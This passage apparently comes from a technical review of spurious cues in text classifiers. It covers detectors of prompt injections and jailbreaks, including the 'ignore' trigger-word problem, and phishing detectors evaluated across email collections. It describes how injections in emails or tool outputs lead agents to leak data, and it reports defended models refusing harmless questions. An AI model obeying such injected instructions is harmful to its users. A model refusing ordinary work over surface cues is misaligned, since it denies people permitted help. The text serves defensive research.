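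The researchers created each kind of cue in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They trained on two sources in which the cue was linked to the label with different strengths, then reversed that link in the test data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for cues produced by the label in film descriptions, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. When the test data kept the cue's usual link to the label, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training.

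Another experiment used real biographies in which gender was associated with profession. Across ten pairs of professions, mean accuracy on biographies with the association reversed rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. But for attorneys and paralegals it rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A further experiment inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. A moderate penalty slightly improved test accuracy, from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as large made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, but accuracy fell to 70.4%.

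These results come from a linear classifier on a frozen language model, so they may not hold for a fully fine-tuned detector. The researchers also arranged the sources to differ in the strength of the cue, which IRM depends on. If two companies suffer the same invoice fraud to the same degree, IRM has no instability to detect and reduces to ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies using naturally occurring sources mostly found little benefit.

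Adversarial removal aims to hide each example's source. A second network is trained to predict the source from the detector's internal representation, while the detector is trained both to classify anomalies and to make that prediction fail. This fails when source and label coincide. In Ling-Spam, where every normal message came from the linguistics list, a representation that hid the source would also hide which messages were spam. A variant that hides the source separately within each class would have no sources to compare, because each class had only one.

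There is less evidence for this method on text. Clark and colleagues report on a related use, in which an adversary discourages a system from answering questions about pictures without using the pictures. On a test with altered answer patterns, accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, and 41.2% and 42.3% with two adversarial methods. Their own method, which combines the system with a cue-only model, reached 52.1%.

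### The comparison with ordinary training

A new method can appear better because its developers tuned it more carefully than the alternatives. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore tested ordinary training and eight other methods under identical conditions, training 45,900 networks on seven collections of images and holding out each domain in turn for testing. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. With settings chosen on the training domains, ordinary training scored 67.0%, IRM 66.0%, Group DRO 65.5%, and two versions of adversarial removal 66.4% and 66.1%.

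The researchers thought ordinary training did well because they used a larger network, randomly altered the training images and tuned carefully. *ERM++* (2023) improved the tuning further and beat the recent specialised methods on the same benchmark.

In one of the seven collections, the colour of handwritten digits was an obvious spurious cue. When the researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% on this collection and ordinary training scored 58.5%. When they used the training domains instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM could reject the cue, but the researchers could not tell from the training data which settings would make it do so. A developer preparing for an unknown fraud also has only training data to guide that choice.

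The other six collections differed mostly in the appearance of the images, such as photographs versus cartoons, and not in how a cue related to the label, so the average is weak evidence against methods designed for a particular cue. The text results from Korakakis and colleagues fit this interpretation. Three methods in their comparison that need no description of the cue improved accuracy by 7.5 to 10 points on a challenge set for MNLI, but by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on average across a broad collection of unfamiliar text datasets. Interpolated learning improved that average by 3.1 points. None of seven remedies solved the problem for detectors of prompt attacks.

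Ordinary training can reduce reliance on a cue if it starts from a better language model and lasts longer. In one set of experiments, accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' challenge set rose from 62.5% for BERT to 77.1% for the larger RoBERTa. It kept rising after accuracy on ordinary examples had levelled off, because the models took longer to learn the exceptions. MNLI contains only 727 examples in which all the words overlap but the answer is not entailment, about 0.2% of the training data. When the researchers removed such examples, even the larger models no longer generalised to the challenge set. A few frauds that contradict the usual pattern may therefore help a developer more than a large number of familiar ones.

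### Whether the general sign is already in the network

DFR's success suggests that networks trained in the ordinary way often learn the general sign but give it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures of water birds and land birds whose backgrounds matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 94% on grey, although its worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures was 38.4%.

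These networks had already trained on a large collection of photographs and may have learned to recognise birds from it. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complex picture. When the digit matched the label perfectly, the networks relied on it completely. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images, the new layer could classify the vehicles too.

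*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* concludes that fine-tuning on biased reviews damages the language model's representation itself, so the weighting is not the whole problem. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the representation included "film" and "music". Afterward, they included "disappointing" and "flawed". The researchers added a penalty for changing the model's parameters during fine-tuning. This method requires no knowledge of the cue and no unbiased data. Its accuracy on the harder test set was 91.3%, compared with 88.9% for DFR with the full unbiased dataset.

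Both explanations fit the numbers. A model fine-tuned on unbiased reviews scored 95.6%, so ordinary training on the biased ones had lowered the score by 42.3 points. DFR, which changes only the last layer, recovered 35.6 of those points, or 84%. On toxic comments it recovered 87% of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may have come from information discarded in earlier layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

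## Detectors of prompt attacks, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have tried several of these remedies on detectors of prompt attacks. A prompt attack is text written to make a language model do something its developer or user has not authorised. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to break its safety rules, for example through role play. In a prompt injection, the text contains instructions that compete with the model's original ones. An injection is indirect if it sits in material the model reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or the output of a software tool.

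Most detectors are small classifiers that read the text before the model acts on it. Many are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and others are probes on the activations of a larger model. Detectors matter most for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A missed attack may lead the agent to send private data to a stranger, and a false alarm may prevent it from finishing an ordinary task.

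The general sign of a prompt injection is an instruction from someone without the authority to give it, much as the request in the invoice fraud didn't fit the sender. But the wording of known attacks is easier for a classifier to learn.

### Trigger words

Many known attacks tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, suspected that detectors had learned to react to words such as "ignore" in any context. They tested this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. To find these words, they ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless prompts that each used one, two or three of the remaining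 words, and people checked the results.

The table gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector.

| Detector | NotInject (harmless) | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
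| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The first three detectors flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their false alarms. ProtectAI v2 provides clearer evidence that trigger words cause false alarms, because its false positive rate tripled on NotInject.

To correct their own detector, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged was likely a spurious cue. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless prompts containing these tokens, added the prompts to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and recall rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. When they continued training the existing detector instead, false alarms fell only to 31.9%. A standard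 method for reducing shortcuts cut false alarms to 13.3% but lowered recall to 65.5%.

NotInject is a favourable test of this remedy because the same language model wrote both the test prompts and the added training prompts, with the same instructions and the same numbers of trigger words. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a similar remedy on harmless prompts from other sources. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on test data from its training sources but flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. No threshold brought the false positive rate on these prompts down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above.

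Shire and Kim then added harmless look-alikes of attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on 600 prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on the prompts from public collections, even when they added more look-alikes. They did not test whether look-alikes from similar public collections would have worked better. They chose the test prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rates are not estimates for everyday traffic.

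The effect of a trigger word also depends on the text around it. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put NotInject's trigger words into harmless prompts for six kinds of application. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the prompts for a programming assistant and 82% of those for a travel assistant, while Deepset flagged 100% of the programming prompts and 17% of the travel prompts. Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own detectors on data generated in the same way as the test prompts. These had false-positive and false-negative rates of about 2% or less on the test prompts, but they detected only 55% of the attacks in BIPIA, an outside benchmark of indirect injections.

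Newer safety classifiers raise far fewer false alarms on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), most flagged between 0% and 4% of the prompts, although Granite flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Most of these are general classifiers of unsafe content, and a low false alarm rate doesn't mean they catch injections. In Li and Liu's test, Llama Guard 3 had almost no false alarms on NotInject but missed most attacks.

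### Position and keywords

A developer can also fine-tune the language model itself to resist injections, using methods such as StruQ and SecAlign. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models trained this way two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often each model refused to answer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

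| Model | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

According to the researchers, the models learned to treat later text as suspicious because attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt.

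They also claim that a single trigger word can raise refusals by up to 50%. That figure compares ordinary prompts with 113 different prompts from NotInject that each contain three trigger words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one word. A better test removed the trigger words from those 113 prompts. The share flagged fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI v2, from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2 (a later version of PromptGuard), from 58.5% to 47.7% for Lakera Guard, and only from 87.6% to 86.7% for Deepset. Trigger words therefore explain most of the false alarms on these prompts for ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, but almost none for Deepset, which must be reacting to something else.

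A keyword can also act as a cue only when the text is about a certain topic. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of harmless texts containing words such as "override", but 45% to 65% when the text was also about security. Models trained with StruQ refused about 70% in both cases.

Li and colleagues argue that the defended models also fail on unfamiliar topics, because their average accuracy fell on three sets of exam questions. This evidence is weaker, since the researchers did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning may instead have made the models worse at answering questions in general.

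### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, measures how much performance a detector loses when the test prompts come from a new source. Unlike the studies above, it doesn't begin with a suspected cue. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, requests for harmful information, indirect injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary questions and emails. The detectors were logistic regression probes trained on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

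The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one held out. The AUROC over all these predictions was 0.912. The probe ranked a random attack below a random harmless prompt in about one of every 250 pairs in the first test and one of every 11 in the second. Across four models from three families, the AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower in the second test, and the gap was largest for the two smallest models.

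Six of the datasets have official test sets, drawn from the same source as the training data. The probe's AUROC on them was 0.997, so they did not reveal the problem either. The table compares accuracy on these test sets with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Dataset in training | Dataset held out |
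|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Ordinary business email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron contains no attacks, so every error on it is a false alarm. The false positive rate was 0.8% with Enron in the training data and 17.4% without it. A company that used such a probe on its email could therefore see about twenty times as many false alarms as it would expect from the official test set.

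In Fomin's benchmark, a prompt's source is an unusually good cue to whether it is an attack. Fomin merged a small collection of password attacks into Mosscap, a much larger one, which left 17 datasets for the held-out tests. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. All 10,114 Mosscap prompts are attacks, and all begin with the same instruction to protect a secret password. A probe that recognises this instruction can label them all correctly without learning what an attack is. A rule that used only each prompt's source, and always chose the more common label in that source, would be right for about 90% of the whole benchmark.

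The activations contain enough information for a probe to do something similar. In cross-validation, Fomin's dataset classifier correctly identified the source dataset for 96.6% of prompts using features extracted from the activations, and for 89.1% using the raw activations.

Single-class datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy on held-out datasets. Accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when Fomin held out each of five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. The source of these prompts does not reveal their label, but a dataset's attacks may still share a phrase or format.

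Holding out a dataset can also remove legitimate evidence about a type of attack. The benchmark has two collections of requests for harmful information. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time and 44.6% when both were held out, so training on one collection helped the probe classify the other. Some of the gap between cross-validation and the held-out tests may therefore come from unfamiliar types of attack rather than spurious cues.

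Poorly chosen thresholds add to the errors. The best threshold varied from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another, and a developer can't find the best one without labelled examples from the new source. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation, by Gate AI, that holds out whole datasets to test whether a threshold still works on new data.

### Features that depend on one dataset

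Fomin next looked for the features responsible. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given token. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role play, and a person can check this by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

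Fomin trained a probe on these features and measured how far each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. The measure is called coefficient retention:

r<sub>j</sub> = the minimum, over datasets i, of w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub>

Here w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. When the datasets are left out one at a time, its weight stays near 2.0 in most cases but falls to 0.06 in one. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03. A negative retention means that the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating a harmless prompt, or the reverse, when a dataset was left out.

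Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 (44%) were for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. The share also rises when more features are counted, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were clearly more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, so comparing the two classes would not have revealed that they were shortcuts. One had a retention of 0.03 because almost all its weight depended on the Jayavibhav dataset.

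Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap accounts for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset and supplies nearly all the password attacks. A feature that detects attempts to obtain a password would probably lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though such an attempt is a real sign of an attack.

### Counter-evidence and failed remedies

Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUROC on held-out datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. If the shortcuts had caused the poor results on new datasets, removing them should have improved those results. Fomin attributes the lack of improvement to other features that carry much the same information, and therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The shortcuts may also have had little influence on the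 held-out results to begin with, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Fomin considers another experiment more direct evidence. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. The probe's overall performance on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs. If the removed directions had contained only source cues, overall performance should have improved. The directions that identify a dataset thus appear to overlap with those that identify an attack, although Fomin notes that this does not prove a causal link.

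Removing these directions was one of seven remedies that Fomin tried. The table gives the change in overall performance on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial removal of the source | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
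| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the seven remedies Fomin tested came close to closing the gap. Adversarial removal was difficult because source and label often coincide, as it would be on Ling-Spam for the same reason. Its results were also unstable, and Fomin did not tune any of the remedies exhaustively. Fomin did not test Group DRO, Just Train Twice or training alongside a cue-only model, so the results do not rule out every method that has worked elsewhere.

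### Released detectors

Fomin mostly tested new probes. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether 15 detectors that developers can already download have the same problem, using BIPIA and tool outputs from two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table gives the recall of six of these detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. PIGuard is the later name of InjecGuard.

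| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Detectors' ranks on BIPIA were uncorrelated with their ranks on AgentDojo (rank correlation 0.01). PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because of its training data, in which Liu found 1,116 BIPIA examples, including complete emails and tables with attacks inserted. The attacks in Liu's test were not among these examples, but they came from the same benchmark and appeared in the same kinds of document.

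PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the nine new ones. Training on an attack's wording therefore gave it no advantage when the surrounding text had an unfamiliar form, although nine new instructions is a small sample. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between the training data examined and any of the test sets.

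An unfamiliar format also caused false alarms. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a tool output that only confirmed a password change, and it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. In another set of AgentDojo outputs, removing the field names and leaving only the values reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a related effect for web pages, where recall was 14 to 16 points lower when detectors read the pages as Markdown, although each page still contained the complete injection.

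Developers benefit from training a detector on the format it will process. One that will process only tool outputs can reasonably specialise in them, but choosing it by its score on emails is risky.

### Language models as judges

Instead of training a detector, a developer can ask a language model whether a text is an attack, but the answer depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions and tested each on indirect injections and harmless prompts.

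| Instructions | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Question with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Model told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last version also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. On the same test, Fomin's probe had a recall of 68.2% and a false positive rate of 3.4%. But when Fomin set the probe to Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate of 0.4%, it caught 20.5% of indirect injections, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%.

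Liu also told two judges what the user had asked for, which makes it possible to recognise an instruction that doesn't belong to the task. At a false positive rate of 1%, the judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks. They caught 15% or less on BIPIA, perhaps because Liu asked them about unwanted actions and many of BIPIA's attacks try to change the answer instead. Both studies used small models from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models perform.

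### AgentDrift

If keywords are common in harmless examples too, a detector has to learn something else. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) applies this principle in a dataset of 12,536 artificial records of agents working in email, banking, web browsing, programming and medicine. Each record lists the agent's steps, including its reasoning, the tool it used and the tool's output. Of these records, 4,000 are ordinary and 5,536 show successful attacks. Another 1,500 show failed attacks, in which the agent reads an injection and refuses to follow it. The remaining 1,500 are "hard negatives", in which a legitimate request looks suspicious, such as when a colleague asks for a report to be sent to the company's own auditors.

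The researchers found at least one of 26 suspicious terms, such as "audit" or "transfer", in 71.0% of successful attacks, 94.7% of failed attacks, 97.3% of hard negatives and 23.9% of ordinary records. A rule that flagged every record with such a term would have a recall of 71% and a false positive rate of about 55%.

A better sign is a message to an address outside the user's contacts and their organisations. This occurred in 53.7% of successful attacks and in no more than 10% of records in any other category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain combined it with the keyword count and four other simple features in a logistic regression. The classifier caught 55.4% of the attacks in the test set and flagged 12.5% of the other records. It caught 88.0% of attacks in which the agent obeyed the attacker from the injection to the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent took one or two harmful steps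 and then recovered. It also flagged failed attacks nearly twice as often as ordinary records, since it could not detect whether the agent had obeyed.

The suspicious wording also misled Llama-3.3-70B, which had written the records. When the researchers asked it to check them, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because their content looked suspicious. People who read 1,200 of the records in full, including 200 hard negatives, found 99.6% correctly labelled.

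AgentDrift makes keywords unreliable, but it accidentally introduced a source cue. Each record has an invented user with a name, a company and a list of contacts. In four of the five subject areas, the programs that generated the different categories ran at the same time, and many of them drew on separate pools of users, so most users appear in only one category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a rule that looked up each test user in the training data and chose that user's most common category. It distinguished attacks from other records with 86.1% accuracy, compared with about 73% for their classifier. In email, where all the categories shared the same users, the rule was right only 47.7% of the time. The researchers recommend replacing names and addresses with placeholders, or keeping each user's records entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

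## Phishing detectors tested across email collections, 2025 to 2026

AgentDrift's source cue was accidental. Most phishing datasets contain a stronger one because researchers take the phishing emails from one archive and the normal emails from another.

### Phishing from one archive, normal mail from another

Few public archives contain both phishing and normal email. Moraes, Baki and Verma (2018), in *Anti-Phishing Pilot at ACM IWSPA 2018*, explain that companies are reluctant to share the phishing emails they receive, and that most people delete them. Normal email is easier to find because court cases and hackers have made several large collections public.

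In *Catching the Phish*, Halgaš, Agrafiotis and Nurse (2019) followed the usual practice of taking phishing and normal emails from different archives. They trained a neural network on 10,000 normal emails from Enron and 9,962 from Nazario, a phishing archive. For a second dataset, they combined 6,951 normal emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters, with 4,572 from Nazario. They sorted each class by date and kept the latest emails for testing, to simulate use on future mail. But the test emails in each class still came from the same archive as the training emails, so a detector could succeed by recognising the archive.

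A classifier could tell the Enron and Nazario collections apart by many cues. The Enron emails mention the company, its staff and its business, and they date from the early 2000s, while Nazario's phishing emails are mostly later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "2001" appears in 20% of the Enron emails and 0.1% of the phishing emails. In naive Bayes, its presence lowers the log-odds of phishing by 5.3, which more than cancels the 3.69 that an improper credential request added in the invoice example. Headers can reveal the source just as well. Enron's are abbreviated and partly blanked out for privacy, so an intact header is a sign that an email came from elsewhere. Halgaš and colleagues avoided that cue by using only the text.

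Moraes and colleagues tried to remove spurious cues from emails for a competition. They replaced every web address with the same placeholder because the addresses in normal mail revealed its source. They considered inserting live phishing links instead, but feared that detectors would learn those links' quirks. They also standardised organisation names, recipient names, domain names and signatures.

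The competition had two tasks, one with only the body of each email and one that added the headers. The team that won the first task had an F1 of 83.5% on it and 93.0% on the second. Another team went from 63.8% to 92.4%. Headers contain useful evidence about the sender, which may explain part of the difference, but the second task may also have been easier because its phishing emails were less varied. Those in the first task came from Nazario, several universities and a text generator, while the second used only Nazario because the other sources lacked full headers.

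### Near-perfect scores

In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) cite published phishing detectors with accuracies of 98.4% for logistic regression, 98.6% for a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) and 99.6% for BERT. They ask why phishing still reaches so many inboxes if detectors are this accurate.

One review covers 100 papers on phishing emails, selected from 562 search results and read in full. Most of the papers used some of the same eight datasets, including Enron, Nazario, SpamAssassin and Ling-Spam, which is built around a linguistics mailing list. Apart from Nazario, these datasets consist mostly of emails from before 2010. Nearly all are in English, and researchers often label ordinary spam as phishing. One SpamAssassin message in such a dataset offers a holiday and a Pentium PC, and catching it does not show that a detector can catch a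 forged request from a colleague.

Pajola and colleagues rebuilt several kinds of detector and found near-perfect results when the training and test emails came from the same dataset. Performance fell when they tested the detectors on other datasets. It was also much lower on E-PhishLLM, a set of 16,616 emails in three languages that they generated with a language model, half of them phishing. Spurious cues could explain this second drop, but so could differences between the new and old emails in age, language and authorship.

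### Training on five collections and testing on the sixth

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, looked for the cues more directly, using six public email collections: Enron, Ling-Spam, SpamAssassin, Nazario, CEAS 2008 (from a spam-filtering competition) and a set of "Nigerian" advance-fee frauds. Their detectors, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, both used TF-IDF, which counts the words in each email and gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset.

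Detectors trained on one collection were unreliable on the others, and their F1 varied greatly depending on which two collections were used. Training on five collections and testing on the sixth gave steadier results, with F1 between 0.82 and 0.90 for logistic regression and between 0.76 and 0.89 for the support vector machine.

Pooling could help by showing the detector more kinds of fraud and by making spurious cues less reliable. For instance, if one collection has both phishing and normal mail from 2008, the date no longer determines the label. The improvement alone does not show how much each effect contributed.

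F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also needs careful interpretation when a collection contains only one class. The Nazario and advance-fee collections contain only fraudulent mail. A detector tested on one of them alone can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is always 100%. An F1 of 0.82 would then mean that it caught 69% of the emails, and 0.90 would mean 82%. Neither figure would measure how often it flags normal mail. On a mixed collection, the same F1 could come from a detector that catches nearly all the fraudulent emails but raises many false alarms.

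Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also trained classifiers to identify which collection an email came from. Logistic regression was right 97.2% of the time and the support vector machine 98.1%. As with prompt attacks, this shows that a detector could use the source but doesn't establish that it does. To check whether the phishing detectors did, the researchers inspected the words with the largest weights and measured the effect of masking suspicious ones. They concluded that the detectors relied partly on dates, web addresses, header text, and names and other markers of particular collections. The held-out results are consistent with partial reliance, because detectors that had learned only these cues would not have kept an F1 above 0.76 on unfamiliar collections.

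Unlike a year, a web address can be good evidence of phishing. An address that imitates a bank's is a sign of phishing in any collection, but the address of Enron's intranet only helps a classifier recognise Enron mail. Masking all addresses removes both kinds of cue, so a drop in performance after masking does not measure only the classifier's reliance on spurious cues.

### When the share of phishing changes

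Performance can also drop between collections without any spurious cue, because the share of phishing differs. If π is the share of emails that are phishing, precision depends on it as follows:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

The table applies this to an invented detector that always catches 90% of phishing and wrongly flags 2% of normal mail.

| Share of phishing | Precision | F1 |
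|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.8% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 83.3% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 31.3% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 0.08 |

Half the emails in Halgaš and colleagues' Enron dataset were phishing, compared with about a tenth of those in the competition data. The share may be even lower in an ordinary inbox. A detector's F1 can therefore fall by half between a benchmark and a company's mail, even if it catches the same share of phishing emails and wrongly flags the same share of normal ones.

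The share of phishing in the training data also affects a detector's scores. Suppose an email's features add 2 to its log-odds of being phishing. A detector trained on equal numbers of phishing and normal emails starts from log-odds of 0 and gives the email a score of 88%. If only 1% of the mail is phishing, the detector should start from log(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 and give the email a score of 7%.

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan found that detectors trained on a high share of phishing kept a high recall at a fixed threshold, but their recall fell sharply once the researchers limited the number of alerts. Detectors trained on a low share had high precision when phishing was common, but they missed much more of it.

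Among 10,000 emails, 100 of them phishing, the invented detector flags 90 phishing emails and 198 normal ones. If the security staff can check only 100 alerts, they have to raise the threshold until 188 of the 288 alerts disappear, probably including some for phishing emails.

A developer who knows the new share of phishing can correct the starting log-odds or move the threshold, which leaves the ranking of the emails unchanged. If phishing becomes rarer but otherwise stays the same, AUROC shouldn't change either, apart from random variation. A spurious cue alters the ranking because it places harmless emails with the cue above phishing emails without it. Reporting AUROC alongside F1 therefore helps distinguish a change in prevalence from a failure to recognise new phishing.

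### Fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three larger language models, which might be expected to rely less on the peculiarities of an archive. The models had 8 to 12 billion parameters. One version of each was trained on Enron emails and spam, and another on a mix of Enron, SpamAssassin and a newer phishing dataset. The table gives F1 in percent, weighted by class size.

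| Model | Enron test, before fine-tuning | Enron test, trained on Enron | Mixed test, before fine-tuning | Mixed test, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.1 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 91.3 |
| Mistral 12B | 47.8 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |

The Enron-trained models and the mixed models were given different tests, so the table doesn't establish Bobe and colleagues' conclusions that varied training data helps some models, especially Gemma, and that Llama can't combine different styles of email. Llama may have scored lower on the mixed test because that test was harder for it. A fair comparison would give both versions of each model the same test. The mixed test also drew on the same three sources as the mixed training data, so it doesn't show how the models would do on emails from a fourth.

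The differences between models are large. Gemma gained 41 points from training on the mixture and 13 from training on Enron, while Llama gained 8 from the mixture and 34 from Enron. The cause is unclear, though all three models used the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others. It is therefore risky to predict from one model how another will respond to more varied data.

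In another version of the training, the models had to identify general signs of phishing, such as an inconsistent address or an unusual request, before answering. Accuracy fell from 68% to 57% for Llama, from 91% to 75% for Gemma and from 84% to 74% for Mistral. Bobe and colleagues suggest that the rigid format may have constrained Gemma, and that writing out the reasoning may require a larger model.

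To find out what the best detector had learned, they used Shapley values, a method of attribution. A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when it joins every possible combination of the other tokens:

φ(f) = sum, over sets S of tokens without f, of [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S with f) − v(S)]

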